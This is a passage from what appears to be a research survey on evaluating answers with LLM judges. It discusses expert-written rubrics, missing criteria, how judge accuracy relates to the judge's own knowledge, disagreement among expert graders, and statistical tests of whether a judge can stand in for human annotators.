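Other problems do not fit the rules at all. In one, a chemist wants to describe a laboratory problem to a friend who was also offered a PhD in polymer chemistry but became a coal miner. A good answer treats the friend as a fellow chemist. The first criterion, that the response "avoids focusing on scientific basics or unnecessary detail", combines two conditions and leaves the judge to decide what counts as basic.

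Splitting criteria into single facts can also produce too many criteria. *FinProBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work, avoids splitting them this finely because a complex task would then need more than 1,000. Its rubrics have between 38 and 49 criteria, written so that two evaluators should agree on each at least 90% of the time. *APEX-Agents* (2026) includes only what a task needs to count as complete, and averages about four criteria per task. A rubric this short is less likely to penalise a good answer for leaving out something optional, but it also checks for fewer mistakes.

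### Criteria that nobody wrote

The main objection to this view is that a judge cannot apply a criterion that its rubric lacks, however well the other criteria are worded. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) treats missing criteria as a separate fault from subjective ones. A reviewer can spot a vague criterion by reading the rubric, but has to think of a missing one independently.

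In Agnoli and colleagues' study, about 1,400 of the 3,474 overviews had rubrics that named no specific harmful claim. Only a more general criterion could have caught any dangerous advice in those overviews, and the 28% figure shows how much such a criterion can miss. The omission matters more when developers use rubric scores as training rewards.

Supporters can reply that a second expert will often notice what the first forgot. For *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of office work, 71 experts reviewed candidate tasks that had 32,274 criteria in total. They made 3,842 recommendations to edit, remove, merge or split criteria, about 12 for every 100 criteria. They also looked for gaps and valid alternative solutions. The number of recommendations shows that first drafts need review, but not how many omissions remained afterwards.

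Another reply is to take criteria from published sources. *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's physicians chose and weighted each point without a visible reason, and generates its own rubrics from clinical guidelines. This makes each criterion easier to trace, but the rubrics cannot capture the knowledge at issue here, which is what experienced doctors know and guidelines leave out.

### Can a model propose the missing criteria?

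If models could suggest most of the criteria an expert would want, the expert would mainly have to choose among them. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, tested this on legal work, mostly due diligence, in which lawyers examine documents for problems before a deal. They took 20 tasks from a public benchmark, each with a set of documents and a rubric written by hand. They developed their system on 16 and kept four for the final test. The rubrics for those four contained 58 to 73 criteria each, and the system didn't see them.

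The system used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the documents in several ways. One process proposed criteria freely. Others worked through contract provisions, followed the same person or company from one document to another, or checked whether stated facts appeared where they should. A final process restored missing figures and references. This produced 336 to 478 candidate criteria for each task. For each criterion in the lawyers' rubric, the same model then judged whether any candidate expressed the same requirement.

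The pools contained 87.6% of the lawyers' criteria on average. With a single request, the same model found 78.2%, averaged over the three types of task. Searching the documents in a new way added 6 to 10 percentage points, while generating more candidates the same way added at most 1.5.

A rubric with 400 criteria is unwieldy, so the researchers ranked the candidates and kept the best 60. Here the results were much worse.

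| Candidates kept | Covered by the automatic ranking | Covered when choosing with the lawyers' rubric in view |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.3% | 81.6% |
| 60 | 34.9% | 87.6% |
| 200 | 72.2% | 87.6% |

Karkehabadi and colleagues conclude that selection limited the system more than generation did. But the ranking came from a formula that scored each candidate by its similarity to its five nearest neighbours in the pool, not from the model's judgment of which criteria mattered. The formula favours requirements the model had generated many times in slightly different words, so near-duplicates can fill the list while an important point that came up only once stays near the bottom. The researchers also tried two ways of selecting criteria with a language model, but both removed useful ones and reduced the overall match with the lawyers' rubrics. Neither result shows that a current model would choose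 badly if asked to assemble 60 criteria with as little overlap as possible.

The generation system already contained some knowledge from lawyers, because the researchers had used the 16 development rubrics to build its library of reusable checks. The single request apparently had no such help, so its 78.2% is more impressive. All these percentages are provisional, since there were only four test tasks and no person checked the matching.

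Even so, the study suggests that it would be sensible for a model to propose a long list of criteria and an expert to select from it and add what is missing. The expert's additions would still matter, because the pools lacked about one in eight of the lawyers' criteria, and on one development task a fifth of the remaining gaps required knowledge from outside the documents. *Xpertbench* (2026) already uses a similar process, in which models draft rubrics from expert reference answers, experts rewrite them, and a second expert reviews the result. However, experts who start from a draft may think less about what it omits.

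### Predicting a verdict from the rubric alone

A complete rubric is useful only if the judge compares the answer with it. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a judge does this. They had four small models answer HealthBench's questions and used Qwen2.5-7B, another small model, to judge whether each answer met each criterion. They then trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the text of the criterion alone.

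The classifier's balanced accuracy, which averages its success on "met" and "not met", was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. The pattern also appeared on a benchmark of research questions outside medicine. Criteria that the judge marked as not met tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "fail" and "not".

Some criteria are harder to meet than others, so knowing the criterion helps to predict the verdict even when the judge takes the answer into account. Similarly, a teacher can often predict which exam question most students will get wrong without seeing their scripts. In Agnoli and colleagues' study, overviews met 91% of the general consensus criteria but 43% of the question-specific ones. The criterion also helps to predict the verdicts of human graders. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the identity of the criterion accounted for 15.8% of the variation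 in physicians' verdicts.

Bagaria and colleagues recognise this problem and ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote two replies for each of 493 criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both replies right in 37.7% of pairs, gave both the same verdict in 44.4%, and got both wrong in 17.8%. Its 37.7% is not much better than the 25% it would get by tossing a coin for each reply.

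In the second test, the reply stayed the same and the criterion was reversed. The verdict changed as expected for 16.8% of the replies from one model and 32.2% of those from another. These figures are harder to interpret, because a reply can fail both versions of a criterion. For example, a reply that doesn't mention antibiotics neither recommends them nor advises against them. Most of the replies whose verdict didn't change had failed both times.

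The first test is therefore more worrying, because it shows that a judge can be given an explicit criterion and still apply it badly, unless many of the paired replies were faulty despite the researchers' manual inspection. But Qwen2.5-7B is far weaker than GPT-4.1 or the models developers now use as judges, and the researchers don't claim to show that the wording of the rubric causes the verdicts. Anyone with a rubric can repeat the test on their own judge by writing a few pairs of answers that differ on a single criterion.

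### The cost of expert rubrics

Patel and colleagues estimate that each GIM problem took about 11 person-hours, or roughly 9,000 hours for the whole benchmark. This includes writing the problem, working out the answer and reviewing everything, so the rubric accounts for only part of it. *ClinConsensus* required 141 physicians. Szymanski and colleagues' dietitians and teachers spent about ten minutes on each scenario, which is closer to the time needed for a first draft, without the review that both benchmarks included.

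Spending 11 hours on a problem is practical when the problem is reused. GIM's developers tested about 50 model configurations, most of them five times, so each problem produced around 250 answers to grade, and the 11 hours come to less than three minutes per answer. A company that wants to grade its chatbot's replies to customers can't reuse rubrics this way, because most questions will be new. It has to use general criteria, or rubrics that a model writes without expert review.

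Expert rubrics therefore suit a fixed set of questions that developers will use many times, particularly where experts can state the required content or name the dangerous mistakes in advance. Examples include questions about drug doses, reviews of a known set of documents, and financial tasks that end in a single figure. The rubrics need updating when the facts change, which is why GIM uses only facts that stay true. Rubrics suit a task less well when good answers can take very different forms or depend on tone. An expert can still write useful criteria for such a task, but the judge will need more knowledge of its own to apply them.

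## The view that more capable judges will supply the missing knowledge

A judge prompt has to include the holding times for chicken only because the judge may not know them. A more capable model might grade all three chicken answers correctly from the original prompt. If models keep improving in this way, much of the effort experts now put into rubrics will become unnecessary.

Models have learned a lot of specialist material. In 2025, three models scored 70 to 74 points on the multiple-choice part of the Polish procurement-law exam in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, where the examiners expected more than 90%. In 2026, GPT-5.4 outscored physicians on questions from clinicians, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed most of the criteria in lawyers' rubrics. These tests differ too much to show how fast models are improving, and they cover answering questions and proposing criteria, not grading.

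Checking an answer is also often easier than producing one, so a judge may be able to grade some answers that it could not have written. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, for example, but multiplying 83 by 97 is enough to confirm them. A legal opinion, however, may not contain everything needed to check it. To detect that an opinion omits the decisive provision, a judge has to identify which provision the question called for, and that is much of the work of answering the question.

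### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested whether judges can grade answers to questions they get wrong themselves. They took 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, the set of chat questions Zheng and colleagues had used, and worked with finance experts to write 160 new ones. One was about how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three analysts with finance degrees marked each answer using a human-written reference, and failed it if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

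Five of the six models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written reference. The table gives the figures from the 2026 revision of the paper for Cohen's kappa between three of these judges and the analysts.

| Judge | Judge's own answer to the question | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
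| GPT-4o | Right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, all three judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions the judges themselves had answered wrongly. The human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa on these questions from 0.16 to 0.81, with the same answers and the same analyst verdicts. The low agreement was therefore probably not due alone to the questions being harder to grade or to the share of correct answers, which also affects kappa. GPT-4o could evidently compare an answer with a solution but had no correct solution of its own. This weakness is partly hidden in an overall figure because GPT-4o answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

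Human-written references helped mainly because they were correct. Much of their advantage disappeared when Krumdick and colleagues compared them with GPT-4o answers that people had checked and found correct. Slightly wrong references led judges to mark correct answers wrong, and could be worse than no reference. Such mistakes are easy to overlook. Of the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were wrong or inconsistent, including one that gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

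These results give the optimistic view some support. If judges do badly on questions they can't answer, models that can answer more questions should make fewer such errors. But the human-written reference helped even on questions the judges had answered correctly.

### Having the knowledge and using it

In *S2J*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025) had models solve problems and choose the better of two answers to each. Models that solved more problems generally judged better, and all of them reached about 95% accuracy when the prompt included the true answer. But the models chose the worse answer for 14.9% to 35.2% of the problems they had solved. GPT-4 made the same kind of mistake with the bookstore problem.

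According to Sun and colleagues, models make these errors because they solve problems less well while judging than when asked only to solve them. The researchers then trained a small model to write its own solution before choosing, and rewarded it for both a good solution and a correct choice. This raised its average judging accuracy on four benchmarks from 67.0% to 72.7%. The model already had some of the missing knowledge, and the training made it use more of what it had.

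Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Before You Judge* that solving and grading are only weakly connected, although their raw results suggest otherwise. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved an F1 of 91% when it graded answers to questions it had answered correctly, and 35% on the others. But the answers it graded were also more often correct in the first group, and all 11 judges in the study marked too many answers as correct. This leniency alone would raise a judge's F1 where more of the answers were correct.

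To remove this effect, Lin and colleagues recorded for each question whether the judge solved it (G), whether the judge graded the answer correctly (J) and whether that answer was correct (A). They then calculated the partial correlation between G and J, which adjusts for A:

r(G,J | A) = (r(G,J) − r(G,A) × r(J,A)) ÷ √((1 − r(G,A)²) × (1 − r(J,A)²))

For example, if solving and grading have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, and correlations of 0.5 and 0.6 with the correctness of the answer, their partial correlation is (0.4 − 0.3) ÷ √(0.75 × 0.64), or about 0.14. In the study, the partial correlation was below 0.3 for 25 of the 33 combinations of judge and dataset, and never above 0.5.

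This calculation may understate the value of knowledge. A lenient judge will pass a correct answer whether or not it knows the subject, so its knowledge helps mainly when the answer is wrong, and a single figure for all answers makes that benefit look smaller. But even when grading wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions they had solved, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 had an F1 of only about 60%.

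Giving each judge its own earlier answer as a reference raised the partial correlation by about 0.35 on average. On MMLU-Pro, it also improved grading by models that could answer more than half the questions. It can make weaker models grade worse, because a judge with a wrong reference may fail a correct answer for not matching it. The method therefore suits strong judges best, which is again what the optimistic view would predict.

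### High marks for a mediocre examinee

An older result seems to contradict *No Free Labels*. *SciEx* (Dinh, Mullov and colleagues, 2024) gave seven models 154 questions from computer science exams at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and had the lecturers mark the answers. The best model earned only 59.4% of the points. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that could read images, earned 58.2%, above the students' average of 45.3%. Yet when GPT-4V graded the exams, its totals correlated at 0.948 with the lecturers'.

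On single questions the correlation was only about 0.7, but errors can cancel out in the total. Suppose a lecturer gives the four answers in an exam 10, 4, 8 and 2 points, and an LLM judge gives them 6, 8, 4 and 6. Both totals are 24, although the judge is wrong by four points on every question. GPT-4V's marks also put the models in *SciEx* in the right order except for two neighbours, but the models' average marks ranged so widely, from 21.5% to 59.4%, that a judge could make many errors and still get the order nearly right.

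Even on single questions, a high correlation doesn't guarantee correct marks. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) points out that a judge can correlate perfectly with human graders while always being too harsh or too lenient. A judge that takes two points off every answer keeps them in the right order but may fail several that deserved to pass.

Reference answers also help reconcile the two studies. Most of the *SciEx* questions came with one, and including it generally improved the grading, so the judges weren't relying only on what they knew. Without reference answers, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude 3 Opus, which the lecturers had placed first. It also agreed with the lecturers less on Claude's answers than on any other model's. Dinh and colleagues suggest that this may be because Claude did better on the exams than GPT-4V. A judge that ranks weaker models well may therefore grade a new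 model poorly if that model knows more than the judge does.

### Weaker and stronger judges on the same answers

*SciEx* also compared three judges on the same exam answers. On text-only questions, with reference answers but no graded examples, Mixtral's grades had a correlation of 0.31 with the lecturers' grades, compared with 0.60 for Llama 3 and 0.70 for GPT-4V. Part of the difference was due to Mixtral's leniency. Without reference answers or graded examples, Mixtral gave full marks to 67.6% of the answers, compared with 15.1% for GPT-4V, and the lecturers agreed with only 18% of Mixtral's full marks.

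*Climate Finance Bench* (2025) compared two judges on 330 answers that human annotators had labelled correct, incomplete or incorrect. Under strict matching, Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the annotators on 54.2% of the answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 68.7%. When "correct" and "incomplete" counted as the same label, both models agreed with the annotators on roughly 84%. The stronger model seems to have been better at detecting that an answer lacked important details, but no better at separating incorrect answers from the rest.

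Newer models showed a similar advantage in *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026), which tested whether LLM judges identified the same borderline research papers as human reviewers. When the judges had to select half of the papers, the overlap with the human selection was about 80% for GPT-5, about 70% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, and about 50% for DeepSeek-V3, which is no better than chance. The test used only 20 papers, so the order of the models is uncertain.

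Stronger judges are also less affected by irrelevant features such as the order of the answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar, a benchmark of how well models compare two answers to the same instruction. Swapping the answers changed 32% of the verdicts of Qwen3-1.7B, the weakest judge, but only 12% to 15% of those of the MiniMax models. The bias was smaller in the stronger judges but still present, and this test did not compare their verdicts with specialists'.

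Two results from 2026 give some idea of what recent judges can do, although neither includes a weaker judge for comparison. In *The Alien Space of Science*, experts and GPT-5.5 compared pairs of AI-generated research reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. This is encouraging for an open-ended task, but there were only ten pairs, and the margin of error for the 68% runs from 54% to 80%.

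The judge in *VADE* (2026) received the evidence and a reference analysis for each question, as did the two human reviewers, one with a background in finance and one in law. The reviewers agreed with the judge on all but 21 of 632 items (96.7%). But an answer had to pass every item, so even with the relevant knowledge in its prompt, the judge reached a different verdict from the reviewers on 11 of the 60 answers. It was more lenient than they were on six of these and stricter on five.

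More capable judges did better in most of these comparisons, but some comparisons used small samples or human graders who may not have been specialists. The comparisons also do not show that the remaining errors will shrink at the same pace, because capable judges can make the same mistakes. Two judges did so in *LitReview Arena* (2026) on qualities where they matched experts poorly.

### Knowledge that no model could have learned

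Some of what experts use in grading has never been published. Suppose two law firms give the same judge the same prompt and the same memo. One firm's partners want a citation for every claim, while the other's want short memos without citations, and the prompt mentions neither preference. The judge reads the same text both times, so it has no basis for passing the memo at one firm and failing it at the other. The two participants who disagreed about whether to extract Nike from #Nike would have caused the same problem. A more capable model can guess which convention is more common, but it will still be wrong for graders who follow the other one.

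The Karlsruhe lecturers noticed a similar problem in the models' own answers to the human–computer interaction exam, where the models lacked course context that mattered for many of the open questions. Students had heard this context in lectures, and a grader who hadn't would also have trouble telling whether an answer reflected it.

A client's circumstances can matter just as much. Advice to sue a supplier may be legally sound but bad for a company that can't replace that supplier. The purpose of grading also affects the verdict, because a teacher may accept a simplification in a beginner's essay that an editor would reject in a textbook. If the prompt mentions neither the client's circumstances nor the purpose of grading, the judge can only assume typical ones.

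A good judge could sometimes at least notice that information is missing. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) examined whether medical answers responded appropriately when the question left out facts about the patient. Four LLM judges had approval rates 14 to 32 percentage points higher than the stricter of two independent clinicians. The gap was smaller against a more lenient clinician, and the comparison covered only 50 answers. It is unclear whether more medical knowledge would close such a gap, because the judges may have known which facts were missing but required less caution.

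### What would vindicate the view

A convincing test of this view would use open-ended questions too recent to be in the models' training data, including many edge cases. Specialists and successive generations of LLM judges would grade the same answers, with every judge given the same short prompt and no reference. The view would be right if the newest judges wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers about as rarely as specialists disagree with one another, and if adding an expert's reference or rubric no longer helped. If the errors stopped falling but a sentence from the expert still removed them, the judges would lack knowledge that greater capability had not supplied.

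Krumdick and colleagues came close to this design by running the same judges with and without a human-written reference. But they chose questions with clear right answers, and their judges date from 2024. Repeating the experiment with current models would show how much a reference still helps. Adding questions with many acceptable answers would test the harder part of the claim.

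## The view that much of the gap is disagreement among experts

When two qualified experts give opposite verdicts on the same answer, an LLM judge has to disagree with one of them. This would have happened to any judge grading the answer that divided the Thai bar examiners, which never named the decisive section. If the judge had been compared with only one examiner, its grade might have been counted as a mistake even though the other examiner would have given the same grade. On this view, many of a judge's apparent errors are of this kind, and neither a longer prompt nor a better model would remove them.

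Experts can give the same answer very different grades. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Hufeld in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. German law exams are graded from 0 to 18, and 4 is normally a pass. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, and only 42% of grades fell within a point of the answer's mean grade. Two graders picked at random would usually differ by less than 6.47 points, because a group of 23 is likely to include someone unusually strict or generous. Even so, a judge that had to match one particular grader would often miss by several points.

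The HealthBench results also fit this view, because GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But a judge could do better than match a second physician.

### The highest agreement a judge could reach

In one comparison on nutrition questions, dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and an LLM judge agreed with them 68% of the time. The rate at which experts agree with each other is usually not the ceiling for a judge, as a simple calculation shows, so these figures don't establish that the judge was only seven points short of perfect.

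Suppose there are two possible verdicts, and each dietitian gives the one that most dietitians would give with probability q. Two dietitians agree when both give the majority verdict or both give the other one, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.75

and q is about 0.85. A judge that always gave the majority verdict would therefore agree with a single dietitian about 85% of the time. It would do better than a second dietitian because it would never depart from the majority itself.

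The same reasoning gives the share of answers, p, on which the actual judge chose the majority verdict. It agrees with a dietitian when both choose the majority verdict or neither does:

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.68

This makes p about 0.75, so the judge departs from the majority on about 25% of answers, compared with about 15% for a typical dietitian. The judge's rate is roughly 1.7 times as high, which is a larger difference than comparing 68% with 75% suggests.

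A judge with an agreement rate of 68% can also be nearly perfect. GPT-5.5 had the same rate in *The Alien Space of Science*, where the experts comparing research reports agreed with each other only 58% of the time. The formula gives a q of 0.70, so even a perfect judge would agree with a single expert only 70% of the time, and GPT-5.5 would have matched the majority of experts on about 95% of comparisons. These figures are an illustration rather than a reliable estimate, because there were only ten pairs of reports.

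The calculation assumes that all answers are equally difficult, so that q is the same for each, but real answers vary in difficulty. At the other extreme, half of them might be so clear that every dietitian gives the same verdict, while dietitians split evenly on the other half. Two dietitians would still agree 75% of the time, but no judge could agree with dietitians more often than that, because any verdict on a contested answer matches only half of them. A judge with 68% agreement would have contradicted all the dietitians on 14% of the clear answers.

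| | All answers equally difficult | Half clear, half evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two dietitians | 75% | 75% |
| Highest possible agreement between a judge and one dietitian | 85% | 75% |
| What 68% agreement implies about the judge | It gives the majority verdict on 75% of answers | It is right on 86% of the clear answers |
| Answers on which five dietitians would divide 3–2 | 16% | 31% |

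The judge is 32 points short of full agreement in both cases. Disagreement among dietitians accounts for about 15 of those points in the first case and 25 in the second. With other mixtures of clear and contested answers, the ceiling would fall between 75% and 85%, so the 75% figure alone isn't enough to tell how much of the gap is due to the judge. Three verdicts per answer wouldn't be enough either, since three dietitians would be unanimous on 62.5% of answers in both cases. Five verdicts per answer would start to show the difference, as the last row of the table shows.

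### When one expert would accept either verdict

The calculation also assumes that each expert has one verdict in mind. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study rating indeterminacy, where a single rater considers more than one verdict reasonable, often because the criterion has several readings. Most grading forms still require the rater to choose one verdict (forced choice). Guerdan and colleagues propose that raters instead mark every verdict that could reasonably apply, and call the marked verdicts a response set.

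Forcing experts to choose between pass and fail can lead a developer to select the worse judge. In an invented example, 70 of 100 answers have a clear verdict, and experts would accept either a pass or a fail on the other 30. When the form allows only one verdict, the experts fail all 30 out of caution.

| | Clear answers judged correctly | Verdict on the 30 contested answers | Agreement with the forced choices | Unreasonable verdicts |
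|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 60 of 70 | Fail | 90% | 10 |
| Judge 2 | 70 of 70 | Pass | 70% | 0 |

A developer who saw only the forced choices would select Judge 1, even though Judge 2 never gave a verdict the experts considered unreasonable. Collecting more forced choices would not help. If 65 of 100 raters fail an answer, all 65 may be certain, or most of them may have thought a pass equally defensible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that developers cannot recover the response sets from forced choices unless the form includes instructions for cases where several verdicts seem reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, a "maybe" option with instructions on when to use it would be enough.

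Their best-known example concerns toxic comments. In the August 2025 version of the paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight judges and Mistral Small ranked seventh when the researchers compared them with forced choices. When they used response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's consistency with human decisions was 30% worse.

But the public dataset behind this example contains only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how many of the raters who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In an earlier version of the paper, with five judges, the best judge changed with this assumption. If up to 20% of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still the best choice. At 30%, Mistral Small made the same decision as the human raters on 84% of comments and Claude on 55%. So forced choices can lead to choosing the wrong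 judge, but this example doesn't establish that they did.

Response sets also let the judge's users decide how to count contested answers. A hospital might fail any medical answer that a physician could reasonably call unsafe, while a tutor might pass any essay that a reasonable marker would pass. But the method depends on raters answering carefully. If they mark both verdicts whenever a decision is difficult, the judge will almost always be counted as correct.

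### Testing whether a judge could stand in for an expert

Neither approach gives a rule for deciding when a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose one in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Their test is whether the judge represents a group of human graders about as well as a member of the group does.

1. At least three people grade the same sample of 50 to 100 answers, and the judge grades it too.
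2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each answer, the researcher measures how well that person and the judge match the remaining people. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the share of the others who gave the same verdict.
3. The researcher calculates the share of answers on which the judge matches the others at least as well as the person does (ρ_judge), and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge (ρ_person). Ties count towards both.
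4. A statistical test checks whether ρ_judge > ρ_person − ε. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 for trained workers such as students, and 0.1 for crowd workers.
5. The researcher repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests.
6. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of the people. The share it succeeds against is its winning rate, ω.

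Suppose three dietitians grade 100 answers and the researcher compares the judge with the first dietitian. The judge matches the other two dietitians better on 15 answers, the first dietitian matches them better on 20, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so ρ_judge is 0.80 and ρ_person is 0.85, which puts the judge five points behind. With ε at 0.2, the test statistic is about −2.5, which is strong enough evidence that the judge is less than 20 points behind, so the judge succeeds against the first dietitian. With ε at 0.1, the statistic is about −0.8 and the judge does not succeed. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it would replace, depending partly on the choice of ε.

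The test treats the group's shared opinion as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the task is to choose a category, a judge that always gives the majority verdict gets a perfect score on their measure. If one dietitian knows about a recently discovered drug interaction and the other two don't, a judge that also doesn't know about it will score higher than one that does. A judge can also pass by beating weak graders, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report who the graders were and how well they agreed. When good graders disagree a lot, however, the comparisons become noisy and the judge is less likely to pass.

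They tried six models on ten datasets, and on nine of the datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompting. No model passed on a set of MT-Bench comparisons when the prompts contained no examples. GPT-4 had agreed with people on MT-Bench about as often as they agreed with one another, but passing the test requires statistical evidence that the judge is not much worse than each person, and similar average agreement does not guarantee that.

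When grading photographs of skin lesions, the models did well on colour but had trouble with asymmetry and irregular borders. Disagreement among expert graders would explain this only if they disagreed more about shape than about colour. Otherwise, the models seem to have lacked skill in judging shape.

Calderon and colleagues designed the test for people who all grade the same answers, which is often impractical with busy specialists. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human verdicts for each answer, replaces one of them with the LLM's, and checks whether the mixed panel agrees about as well as the all-human panel. LLMs passed in about half of its experiments on real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

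### Human-written and model-written legal solutions

*BenGER* applies the original test to German law exams, where students must state the relevant rule, define its elements, apply each one to the facts and draw a conclusion. For the comparison with human graders, Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions, three for each of 15 tasks, with one by a person working without AI, one by a person using it and one by an LLM. Three reviewers from a pool of five graded each solution blind. The person who had set the task, and knew the intended solution, also graded each solution.

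The main judge was GPT-5.4-mini, which received the task, a reference solution and a ten-dimension rubric worth 100 points in total. Its average score was almost identical to the blind reviewers'. On a given solution, its score was typically 10.8 points from the mean of the three blind reviews, while the reviewers' highest and lowest scores were 23.9 points apart on average. If the reviewers' scores followed a bell curve, a fourth reviewer would typically be about 13 points from the mean of the other three. By this rough estimate, the judge was no further from the group than another reviewer would have been, which is what we would expect if much of the gap is disagreement among experts.

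Nagl and colleagues then tested in two ways whether the judge could replace a reviewer. The first test used the blind reviewers as the standard, as in the steps above. The second used only the task setter's grade and checked whether the judge came about as close to it as each blind reviewer did.

| Standard | Solutions | ε | Reviewers the judge succeeded against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other blind reviewers | Human-written | 0.15 | 3 of 5 |
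| Task setter | Human-written | 0.20 | 3 of 5 |
| Task setter | Model-written | 0.20 | 0 of 5 |

The judge passed both tests on human-written solutions and failed completely on model-written ones. Nagl and colleagues describe ε = 0.20 as the stricter setting, but a larger ε makes the test easier to pass, so the judge failed under the more lenient setting. Five other judges were given the first test, and only Claude Opus 4.7 passed, again with 3 of 5. The highest score among the other four was 2 of 5.

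These results are uncertain. The blind reviewers each graded between 7 and 21 solutions, far below the recommended 50 to 100, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 60% winning rate runs from 15% to 95%. There was even less data for model-written solutions. Fifteen solutions each received three blind reviews, an average of nine reviews per reviewer, so the judge may have failed because there was too little data to rule out a large shortfall. Nagl and colleagues call the passes a promising direction, not an established result, and the failure should be treated with the same caution.

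Some other evidence suggests that the judge had more trouble with model-written solutions. All six judges had lower winning rates on them, and GPT-5.4-mini's scores correlated less well with human grades (0.64, compared with 0.76 for human-written solutions). If disagreement among experts explained the whole gap, the judge should have remained about as close to the task setter as the reviewers were, whoever wrote the solution.

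The researchers do not identify the cause. They report that the judge's remaining disagreements with people concentrate on presentation and on results reached by different reasoning from the reference solution's. Differences over presentation could easily be a matter of taste. But a judge that marks down a sound alternative argument has made a false rejection, even when other reviewers disagree with one another.

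### Disagreement, expert error and missing knowledge

The same mismatch between judge and expert can have different causes. For example, two dietitians might reject the chicken answer that recommends holding the centre at 145°F for ten minutes. One believes that only 165°F is safe, an error that the table of holding times can correct. The other knows the table but rejects the answer because most home cooks can't keep meat at a constant temperature for that long, which is a legitimate disagreement about what advice should achieve. A judge that accepts the answer will disagree with both. If it also accepts four minutes at 145°F, it lacks the figures for poultry or isn't using them, and disagreement among dietitians doesn't explain that error.

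The usual record of one verdict per expert does not show whether experts disagree because of fatigue and carelessness or because of a settled difference of opinion. If the same experts graded some answers again a few weeks later, without seeing their earlier verdicts, the results would show how much they disagree with themselves. They should reverse many verdicts if the cause is fatigue or carelessness, but few if their opinions are settled.

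Experts could also give their reasons and response sets before seeing their colleagues' verdicts, then reconsider after reading the other side's reasons and checking any disputed facts. If the first dietitian changes her verdict after reading the table, her original verdict was an error, but if the second dietitian and her colleagues all keep theirs, the disagreement is real. The experts should submit their revised verdicts privately, since junior staff may otherwise defer to a senior colleague.

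Answers on which experts agree are the most informative about the judge. The disagreement view explains much of the gap if the judge departs from experts mainly where they are divided, but very little where it contradicts five experts out of five. The view probably explains very little of the gap in the Polish procurement exam, although the committee recorded only one joint mark for each submission. The gaps there are at least 48 points, larger than the average spread of about 36 points on the same scale among Hufeld's 23 graders.

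Unanimous experts can still be wrong, like the processors who used the beef figures for poultry, so disputed facts need checking against an outside source. If the experts are right, the next step is to give the judge the fact or convention they relied on and have it grade the answer again. A corrected verdict would suggest that the judge lacked this information or failed to use it.

The 15 model-written solutions in *BenGER* would be a good place to start. The reviewers and task setters could explain their grades on the few solutions where the judge's grades differed most from theirs, and more reviewers could grade the same 15. This would take much less work than a new benchmark and could show whether the judge had missed legal errors, penalised valid arguments or merely preferred a different style.

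## Whether the missing knowledge is absent from the prompt or from the model

When an LLM judge contradicts experts who agree with one another, the problem may be in the prompt or in the model. If the prompt omits something the experts relied on, the developer can ask them for it and add it. If the model couldn't apply that information even when given it, only a better model will help. A wrong diagnosis wastes money, because experts charge for their time and a larger model usually makes every verdict cost more.

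Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, give a condition for what a judge needs to see, which they adapt from the theory of regulators such as thermostats. Let w be the circumstances that determine whether an answer is acceptable, a(y, w) the correct verdict on answer y in those circumstances, and h(w) the part of them that reaches the judge. The judge has enough information only if

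h(w) = h(w′) implies a(y, w) = a(y, w′) for every answer y.

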